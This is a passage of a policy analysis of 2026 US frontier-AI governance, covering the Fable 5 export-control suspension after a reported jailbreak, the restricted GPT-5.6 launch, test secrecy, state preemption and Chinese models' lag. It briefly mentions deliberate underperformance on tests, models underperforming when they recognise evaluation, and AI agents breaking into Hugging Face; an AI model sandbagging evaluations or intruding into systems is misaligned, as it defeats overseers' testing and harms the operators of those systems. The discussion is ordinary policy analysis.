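Mayer Brown thinks the department took the last of these positions in the letter, which would conflict with its earlier guidance. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export control as long as no source code or technology was transferred. All three opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. The bill is fairly weak evidence that existing law didn't cover remote use, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. The opinions are harder to dismiss, because companies had built their services around them.

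There is also a case for applying export controls to frontier models. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the legal framework plausible on its face.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. Since Lutnick withdrew the order within weeks, a court may never have to decide whether it did.

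On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, questioned whether the department had followed the 2018 act, which requires interagency consultation and public notice before it identifies an emerging technology. Their letter was published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). In July Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required. He compared is-informed letters with ordinary licence applications, but that comparison doesn't settle what the act requires for emerging technologies.

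### What set it off

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and that the government learned of it. Anthropic confirmed Amazon's role on 30 June. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had earlier described the source as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. The official reason, stated in the letter, was the risk of use by foreign military intelligence.

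Much of the rest of the account comes from unnamed sources. Several news organisations reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about the finding on Thursday 11 June. Kessler would not confirm this to Congress and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

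Accounts of that Friday also conflict. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation. The person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had previously told the company of a national security threat. These accounts may be compatible, because Politico also reported that Amodei spent several calls arguing that the jailbreak was narrow. The two sides could have discussed the same finding for hours without agreeing that it was a threat.

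Nearly all the public evidence about how serious the jailbreak was comes from Anthropic. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers could run the same comparison if they had the report. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", but the administration published nothing to support this.

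Even if the finding was minor, an official could worry that it might point to a more serious gap in the safeguards. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a person who gets just past them is still some way from anything dangerous. The company's view is that Amazon's researchers got only that far. But Anthropic itself thought it likely that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, although thousands of hours of testing had not produced one. The official's worry applies at any time to any powerful model with safeguards, so it would have been a reason not to release Fable 5 at all. It also has little bearing on Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards by design because Anthropic had chosen its users.

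No agreed scale existed for judging such findings. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, though Anthropic's case was strongest on the first.

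### Who lost access

The direct damage to most customers was probably modest. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. The damage was potentially larger for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially a few weeks earlier to go public, at a valuation above $900 billion.

Defenders lost more, because they valued the models mainly for the ability that worried the government. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same weakness Amazon had found, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Partners in the United States that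 operate or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, while those abroad waited longer. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed in the meantime, so the size of this loss is unknown.

Allied governments had no warning either. Axios reported that losing access had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, and Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The order came just before the G7 leaders met in France. Newsday (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist". He pressed Washington not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American companies might lose value if they could suddenly switch off access. He also promised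 more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

Some Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington could cut off their access at will. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. The order's wording supports this view, since it treated every foreign country alike and gave a security reason. But a foreign hospital still loses access to the model, whether or not anyone intended that.

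### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still off, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

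OpenAI agreed, and from 26 June only a small group of partners had the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that officials were to approve customers case by case, and that it was unclear what made a customer eligible. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders, foreign partners and others. In OpenAI's own tests, the model found flaws in two browsers but did not build a complete working attack on either, and it fell short of the company's Critical level.

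The request did much less damage than the letter because the delay was short and came before launch, so nobody lost a tool they were already using. But the request was harder to challenge, because an informal request doesn't cite a statute or impose a duty. The letter did both, so Legion LegalTech could challenge it in court.

### Was it a success or a warning?

On one reading, the government did its job in June. It faced a risk that its framework did not yet cover, acted about a day after the reported warning from Amazon, and lifted the controls once it had what it wanted: a better filter and promises of earlier access for government testers, staff to work alongside them, and faster reports of serious jailbreaks. Passing a new law would have taken longer than the restrictions lasted. Some critics accept part of this reading. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand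 (2026), five senators wrote that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns.

They and most lawyers who wrote about the episode complained that nobody outside the government could tell what standard it had applied. The senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and how a company could appeal. Without published criteria, it was also hard to rule out that the government was acting on a grudge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the new order. Sacks denied any connection. The request to OpenAI gives his denial some support, because it shows that officials were also worried about another company's model of similar strength, although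 they used a much gentler method.

The case for acting quickly is good, but it doesn't justify such a broad order. The second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to repair the safeguards. The first letter could have done the same, and could also have let the partners who already had Mythos 5 keep it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that Washington has only "blunt tools" for such problems and no proportionate remedies. A deadline of a few days to fix the filter would have been a proportionate remedy.

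Waiting even a few days would have been dangerous if a Chinese-linked group really was using the jailbreak. But in that case Anthropic was best placed to find and close the group's accounts, and Anthropic says nobody in the government told it to look for them.

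## How clear and predictable can the rules be?

A rule is clear if a developer can tell what it requires. It is predictable if the developer can tell how officials will apply it and when they will change it. Companies usually ask for both, but a rule can have one without the other.

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic was fairly clear, since it required a licence before any foreign person used two named models. It was not predictable, because the department had published no criteria for imposing or lifting the requirement. The White House Accord is more predictable but less clear, because its signatories know that their minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 but have yet to agree what they are. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that some commentators have questioned how clear and strict the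 controls will be.

A threshold of 10^26 training operations is clear and predictable, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts and only a legislature can change the threshold. Such a rule can still be a bad one, and this threshold is a poor measure of danger.

The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is neither clear nor predictable for most developers. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model." Agencies must "develop and maintain" the classified test, which Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) takes to mean that the test will change as models improve. Cooley contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying models are public. Because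 the American test is secret, it could change without most companies knowing.

Shortly before the agencies finished their framework, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the scheme was really voluntary. The finished framework did not answer these questions for outsiders, because the White House kept even the testing metrics secret, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

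### The case for publishing the criteria

The simplest argument for predictable rules is that developers could plan. A company that expects its model to be covered can allow a month for government testing, line up partners and give customers a realistic launch date. If it can't tell whether the model will be covered, it has to delay every launch or risk a late request like the one OpenAI received for GPT-5.6.

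Publishing the criteria would also let people outside the agency check its officials. A court can determine whether an agency followed its own criteria only if it can find out what they were, and a legislator who wants to replace the framework needs the same information.

Officials who must apply published criteria also have less room to favour their friends. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election but refuses the Democrats. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and is openly hostile to Trump in its article. But the order gives officials a part in choosing a model's first users without setting criteria, which would be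 a weakness under any president.

A more immediate complaint, which Stan reports, is that previewing the framework only to selected companies entrenches the largest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Rocco's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework* reports that the letter had 28 signatories from the left and right.

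How much the smaller companies lose depends on whether the framework covers them. If it exempts cheaper open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026), many of the excluded developers have nothing to prepare for. But they know about the exemption only from the press, and nobody has published how cheap or open a model must be to qualify. A small company with an unusually strong model is in the worst position, because it can't tell whether its model is still exempt.

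### The case for secrecy

A developer that wants to avoid government review could train its model to score low on a published test, whereas the usual worry with AI tests is that developers will train for high scores. Suppose a model solves 75 of 100 published tasks and the threshold for review is 60. The developer could train it to fail 20 of the tasks it can solve, which would lower its score to 55 but leave nearly all its hacking ability intact. If the tasks are secret, it is much harder to lower the score without making the model less capable.

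Keeping test tasks secret doesn't prevent sandbagging, because a model might underperform whenever it recognises a test, whether or not its developer has seen the tasks. Publishing the tasks can also inflate a score by accident, as may have happened with Astra on ExploitBench.

The other argument is that publishing details of the tests can reveal sensitive information about the government. If the NSA builds a task around a flaw that only it knows about, publishing the task reveals the flaw. A list of the systems it tests models against could also show foreign attackers which defences it trusts. A Semafor column argued that the guidelines are mainly useful for giving the government a head start on offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

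These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but weaker reasons to hide the kind of ability that brings a model under review. OpenAI publishes its definitions of High and Critical, and a foreign intelligence service would learn very little from reading that a model is covered if it can break into fully updated browsers.

### Publishing the procedure and hiding the tasks

A government does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It could divide the material like this:

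| Part of the review | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and by when | Yes | Reveals nothing about attack or defence |
| How to appeal | Yes | A company needs to know before it takes part |
| Skills tested and score required | Yes | Of little use to anyone who can't see the tasks |
| Old tasks | Yes, once the flaws in them are fixed | Developers can practise on them |
| Current tasks | No | Developers could train for them, and they may expose secret flaws |
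| Reasons for a decision on one model | Only to its developer | They may describe how to misuse the model |

The White House could publish the voluntary framework and keep the benchmark secret without amending the order. Section 3(a) of the order's text in the Federal Register requires a classified process for benchmarking models, but section 3(b), which covers the framework, doesn't mention classification.

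A developer could use old tasks to estimate its result in advance, provided there were enough of them. Suppose the required score is 60 per cent and a model solves 14 of 20 practice tasks. Its true success rate could be from about 48 to 85 per cent, so the developer can't tell whether the model will be covered. If it solves 140 of 200, the range narrows to between 63 and 76 per cent, and the developer can plan for a review. This works only if the practice tasks are as hard as the secret ones. Agencies would also have to keep making new tasks as they released old ones.

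Appeals are harder to arrange, because a company can't easily dispute a test it isn't allowed to see. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the tasks on its behalf, or rerun the test with new ones. The company would have to trust these reviewers, but at least someone other than the official who made the decision would have reviewed it.

The division would not have prevented the dispute in June, which began with a jailbreak found after release rather than a test score. To prevent a dispute like that, the published procedure would also have to cover what happens after a model is released.

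### Is the voluntary scheme really a licence?

The Center for American Progress calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the administration now influences the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, reached a similar conclusion on 26 June. Its author had called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime when Trump signed it, and saw the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

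Latham & Watkins stresses that the framework is expressly voluntary and is not a licensing regime, while Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Both descriptions can be true, since the first is about the framework's text and the second is about its likely effect.

The Center for American Progress says the June export controls starkly contradict the order. They conflict with its spirit more than its wording, because section 3(c) does not limit the government's powers under other laws.

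Under an ordinary licence, a company must ask before acting, an official can refuse, and the company faces a penalty if it goes ahead anyway. The order has none of these features. The letter to Anthropic had all three, but only for foreign users of two models. OpenAI in effect asked before its broad launch and waited for an answer, but nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused to do so.

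Two cases in two weeks, both before the framework was finished, are enough to make a sensible company treat a request almost as an order. They don't show that every powerful model now needs approval. The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a developer that declined to take part, released a powerful model and suffered no consequences.

The Foundation for American Innovation's sharper complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Semafor's columnist partly agrees about the facts but is less alarmed. He compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and technical progress, and concludes that the government has no reliable test yet, so it isn't hiding one.

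That may be true of any test that could certify a model as safe in general. It is less convincing for hacking, because British testers and the developers already have useful tests. The NSA also has tests, but outsiders can't judge them. Even without a mature test, officials could publish who decides, how long they have and what evidence they consider. A company also has more need of an appeal when officials rely on judgement instead of a reliable test.

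A formal licensing law could therefore be more predictable than the voluntary scheme, because it could set conditions and deadlines and let a company go to court. The Center for American Progress asks Congress for something similar. It would accept a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional vote to override the decision. But a licensing law would give officials a permanent power, which a later administration could use more widely than Congress intended.

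### Fixed numbers and flexible standards

Fast change makes it hard for a rule to be both clear and accurate. If a legislature sets a fixed threshold, such as a score of 60 per cent on a named test, everyone can tell whether a model has reached it, but the threshold soon stops separating dangerous models from the rest. OpenAI retired two of its three cyber tests less than seven months after using them to support its first High label, but a statute that named them would still be in force.

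A flexible standard such as "severe cyber risk" doesn't go out of date in the same way, because officials can apply it to abilities nobody foresaw when the law passed. But a developer and a regulator can look at the same results and disagree about whether the risk is severe. The developer may learn whether the risk counts as severe only after it has paid to train the model.

Legislators keep using numerical thresholds because they are easy to check. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, used the same 10^26 threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the Utah bill also reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. Using the same threshold in several laws at least makes compliance simpler for companies.

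Numerical limits are most useful when officials have to decide thousands of similar cases, as with speeding drivers. A handful of companies release frontier models, a few at a time, so officials can judge each one individually. That favours a flexible standard in the statute, provided an agency also publishes the test result that currently meets it. Companies would then have a number to plan around, and the agency could change it without waiting for Congress. The agency would also gain power over how far the law reaches, so Congress would need to make it give public reasons for each change.

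### Revising the rules without surprising people

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes several ways to keep AI rules current, including fixed review dates and responses that officials announce in advance. Its framework is for public bodies such as ministries, courts and regulators. Xavier supports these proposals with reasoning and acknowledges that the article doesn't test the framework empirically.

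Xavier suggests reviews every three or six months. How often they are needed depends on the speed of progress. The table shows how much a cyber time horizon would grow between reviews if it doubled every eight, 4.7 or three months. British testers estimated the first two rates in November 2025 and February 2026, and the third is hypothetical.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
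|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 16 times |
| 3 years | 23 times | about 200 times | about 4,100 times |

The three-year figures are arithmetic, not forecasts, but they show why fixing a threshold for three years is risky unless progress is slow. A yearly review might be enough at the slowest rate, but at the faster ones officials would also need a way to revise the rule between reviews.

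Frequent reviews make the rules harder to predict. If a model takes a year to develop and the rule changes every three months, the developer may face four different thresholds before it finishes. An agency could reduce the problem by announcing review dates well ahead and judging each model by the version of the rule in force when the developer submits it. Some developers would then hurry to submit before a stricter version took effect, though submitting an unfinished model would be a poor choice.

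Announcing responses in advance helps when nobody can predict when an event will happen. For example, if someone finds a serious way around a model's safeguards, a rule could give the developer five days to fix it before officials may restrict the affected function. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have known what to expect in June once Amazon's researchers had found their jailbreak.

Xavier wants such responses to start automatically. That would prevent officials from ignoring an awkward result, but tests produce false alarms, and each one could trigger an expensive shutdown. It would be safer to start closer monitoring automatically and let a named official decide whether to order a shutdown, with a requirement to give reasons.

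Expiry dates limit the damage from a bad rule, and their effect depends on who must act to stop the rule from expiring. If an emergency restriction lapses after 30 days, the government has to justify keeping it. If a law suspends state rules for three years, the state rules return unless Congress agrees on a replacement. A company would know when its position might change but not what would replace the law, so an expiry date can only postpone the uncertainty in some cases.

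Rules can also be designed from the start to remain usable whether progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates, as Xavier proposes. One way is to cover any model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones available. The Center for American Progress quotes such a definition, which adjusts automatically as models improve. Used alone, it would cover the best models even if none were dangerous, and it would stop covering a dangerous model once better ones appeared, although the older model could do as much damage as before. A fixed minimum level of hacking ability, revised on schedule, would correct both problems.

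### State laws and a national rule

Developers also need to know whose rules apply. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, could give them a single answer, and the technology industry has pressed for it. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, argues for a unifying federal statute, saying that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

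At a Washington panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also warned that states might define AI products differently and that small businesses would find the differences hardest to afford.

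CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate is weak evidence because it rests on CCIA's own assumptions about how quickly people adopt AI and how much it raises productivity. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those totals cover AI in general, so they don't show how many state laws give frontier developers conflicting duties on cyber risk.

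States reply that a freeze would leave them unable to respond to new dangers. In June, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan House proposal that would limit preemption to three years. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze in a House draft called the Great American AI Act and warned that companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, told the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". At the rate the British testers estimated in February, models' cyber time horizons would grow about 200-fold in three years.

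Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) defends the time limit, arguing that temporary preemption gives Congress room to write a national framework without locking in permanent rules before people understand the technology. That works if Congress passes a framework before the preemption ends, but neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

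Attempts to override state laws without a federal statute have made the rules less clear. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Butler's group denies the commission has that power. Colorado had already replaced its law before any court ruled on it. Even a company that fully understood a state law in 2026 might not know whether it would be enforceable a year later.

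On 19 November Lori Trahan outlined a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand. The July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. She had not released the full text of the rewrite by the end of November.

A federal minimum can be hard to apply because someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law requires incident reports within 15 days and covers unreleased models, while a state law requires them within three days but covers only released ones. Neither law is stricter on every point. A developer could still obey both by following the stricter requirement in each case. That would be a burden, but the laws would not contradict each other as they do in Schruers' example. Trahan could make the minimum clearer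 by having courts compare the laws one duty at a time, or by naming an agency to decide.

The two sides are closer on serious cyber risks than they seem. Fiefia wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Butler thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that a common standard would then leave fewer conflicts to resolve. A national rule on frontier models' hacking ability could satisfy both if it was strong enough and took effect before the state laws it replaced stopped applying.

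## Does protecting national security hold back the domestic AI industry?

A rule that keeps a dangerous model away from attackers burdens the developer, even if the rule is clear and predictable. When officials delay a release, the developer loses sales during the months when its model is the best on the market. When they restrict who may use the model, the developer loses the excluded customers, perhaps to a foreign rival. Disclosing the model to officials and auditors takes staff time and creates more places where technical secrets can leak.

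American security agencies count the lead of American AI companies as a security asset, because the agencies use the models themselves and an adversary with weaker models is at a disadvantage. A government considering a restriction therefore has to weigh more than the company's financial loss against the public's safety. The restriction can make the country safer this year by keeping a capability from criminals, but less safe later if it helps a rival state catch up. The size of that problem depends on how much the restriction reduces the lead.

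### Where the two aims agree

Egan, Michaels and Withers argue in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that managing risk helps to keep the American lead in AI. Their November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that a catastrophe could turn the public against AI, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades.

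The comparison is loose. American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders before Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. AI incidents have so far done little visible damage to the industry's finances. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. On 19 November Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion in the largest share listing to date, and its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But neither incident shut down a hospital or a power grid, and voters may be less tolerant than investors.

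Protecting national security also helps the domestic AI industry when the people who defend computer systems pay for its models. Banks and hospitals that use frontier models to find flaws in their own systems are customers, as are security agencies. A restriction that denies defenders access to a model costs its developer sales and leaves flaws unfixed. It may also push defenders towards foreign products. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The strongest open-weight models in recent government tests were Chinese.

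### How far behind is China?

The argument for light rules is that American rules mostly bind American companies. If a Chinese developer publishes a model of similar strength, attackers will have the capability anyway, and American companies will have lost time and customers for nothing. Vice President JD Vance made a broader version of this argument in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive restrictions would paralyse a very promising technology. The June restrictions strengthened the argument, because foreign customers learned that they could lose an American model overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries keep open-weight models as one of several hedges against that happening again.

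This argument depends on the claim that Chinese models are close behind, which government testers have measured. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the British and American testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code inside the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing that software to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24 per cent.

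Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, where an attacker can take over the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, or about 49 per cent. Chance can't explain a gap that large, because a model with no successes in 41 attempts is very unlikely to have a true success rate above 9 per cent.

Kimi K3 came closer to the leading American models on the 32-step simulated attack. It got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. With so few attempts, the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap than the number of completed attacks. Kimi K3 can therefore sometimes break through a small, weakly defended network from a foothold inside it, but is much further from building a working attack on an up-to-date browser.

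The gap may be smaller for a criminal than these results suggest. The testers ran the American models without the safeguards a criminal would encounter in the products, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

AISI has also estimated the lag in months by finding which older closed model each open-weight model performs most like. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On the simulated networks, it performed most like Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. That gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025.

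The range doesn't fit every model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, trailed by five months on the short tasks. But on the 32-step attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest cyber models even when it was released. AISI gives the results from simulated networks less weight because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

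Lower prices narrow the gap further. At advertised prices, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. Extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of getting past the hard steps, but many real targets are easy to attack.

AISI cautions that its estimate can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. About three months after Mythos was announced, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed the same simulated attack, though less often. But Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading models in building exploits, the area where Mythos had most exceeded the trend.

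Light regulation is probably not the main reason for the American lead in AI. Egan and colleagues report that American private investment in AI came to $109.1 billion in 2024, almost 12 times the Chinese figure, and that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. A month of government testing does not change the country's advantage in investment or computing power. A supporter of light rules could answer that the United States is only months ahead despite this investment, so it has little lead to lose. This argument has some merit, although the private investment figures exclude Chinese state spending.

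### What a hold costs and what it buys

The simplest estimate of what the 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 could cost divides the length of the hold by the length of the lead:

30 days / 7 months ≈ 14%

30 days / 4 months ≈ 25%

The table does the same for other cases, using the 12 days that officials held back the broad launch of GPT-5.6, the 90-day period in earlier drafts of the order, and the longest lag AISI measured in 2025, which was 10 months.

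| Length of hold | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 10-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| 30 days | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 90 days | 74% | 42% | 30% |

The lead has shrunk since 2025, so a hold that was tolerable then uses up a larger share of it now. This is another argument against the 90-day version.

But in practice, the developer's researchers keep working on the next model during the hold, while the calculation assumes that only its rivals make progress. Suppose a company would otherwise release a new model every January, May and September. If each one needs a month of review, the releases move to February, June and October. Customers get each model a month later, but the delays don't accumulate, because work on the next model continues during each review. The government has the model throughout the review, so its own agencies lose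 no time. The company mainly loses a month of being ahead in the market.

If a new model would bring in an extra $6 billion a year, a 30-day hold could still delay or eliminate about $490 million of revenue. A company that had planned to spend that money on computing power might develop its next model more slowly. This is the most plausible way for a short review to reduce the national lead. A restriction on foreign customers could do more harm than a short delay, because customers who switch suppliers may not come back.

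The length of the lead also limits how long a restriction can protect anyone. If open-weight models reach a given level four to seven months after the best American ones, keeping an American model from the public denies attackers that capability for about the same time. After that, the developer still loses customers because of the restriction, but attackers can get the capability from open-weight models. If AISI's figure for the lag had applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models of similar strength would have appeared between early August and early November 2026.

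AISI describes the lag as a chance for defenders who have the best closed models to prepare. How much they gain depends on how fast they fix flaws. If they fix 10 per cent of the remaining serious flaws each month, they will have fixed 34 per cent after four months and 52 per cent after seven. If they fix nothing, the restriction only postpones the attacks. Officials should therefore review a restriction as soon as testers find an open-weight model that can do the same things, because the restriction's main benefit will have gone.

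### The encryption precedent

Opponents of export controls on AI often point to the American controls on encryption in the 1990s. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. Companies could sell it at home, but the version they could freely export generally used keys of only 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by a key of this length in eight days.

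Foreign companies sold stronger products, and free encryption software spread over the internet. Supporters of one program, PGP, printed its source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls. But in 2015 researchers showed that many websites still accepted the weakened export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

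The comparison works well for open-weight models. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's parameters. No government can recall the copies. If Washington banned American companies from publishing models of the same strength, users abroad would use Kimi K3 instead, just as they turned to other encryption products in the 1990s.

The comparison with 1990s encryption controls works badly for models that run only on their developers' computers. Customers never receive the model, so they can't copy it onto a disk or print it in a book, as people did with encryption code. The developer can cut off a single user or country, or block a single kind of request. A control on a hosted model can therefore keep it from most foreign users until someone steals the parameters or a rival catches up. Domestic developers also have a lead to protect, whereas in the 1990s foreigners already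 had strong encryption. The case for some control is also stronger because a frontier model can carry out an attack, while encryption mainly protects people.

A mistaken export control also does more harm when it can be enforced. A foreign company that had installed weak American encryption in 1996 could keep using it whatever the US government did next. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, had no contractual remedy. For hosted models, the risk that officials will use export controls too broadly is greater than the risk that the controls won't work.

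### Market pressure and binding tests

The case for binding tests is that competition rewards a company for releasing early. Woodward and Rogoyski describe developers that cover heavy debts and enormous training costs by announcing a stream of small improvements. According to a leaked 2023 Google memo they cite, no AI company had a "moat", a lasting advantage that would keep rivals out. A company that could lose its place in months has reason to shorten its safety tests.

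A simple game shows how this can happen even if every company would like more testing. Suppose two developers each decide whether to test a model for another month or release it now. The invented numbers are their profits, with developer A's first:

| | B tests for a month | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for a month | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| A releases now | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B tests, A earns 12 by releasing now and 10 by testing. If B releases now, A earns 8 by releasing now and 6 by testing. A earns more by releasing now whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release now and earn 8 each, but under a rule that required both to test, each would earn 10.

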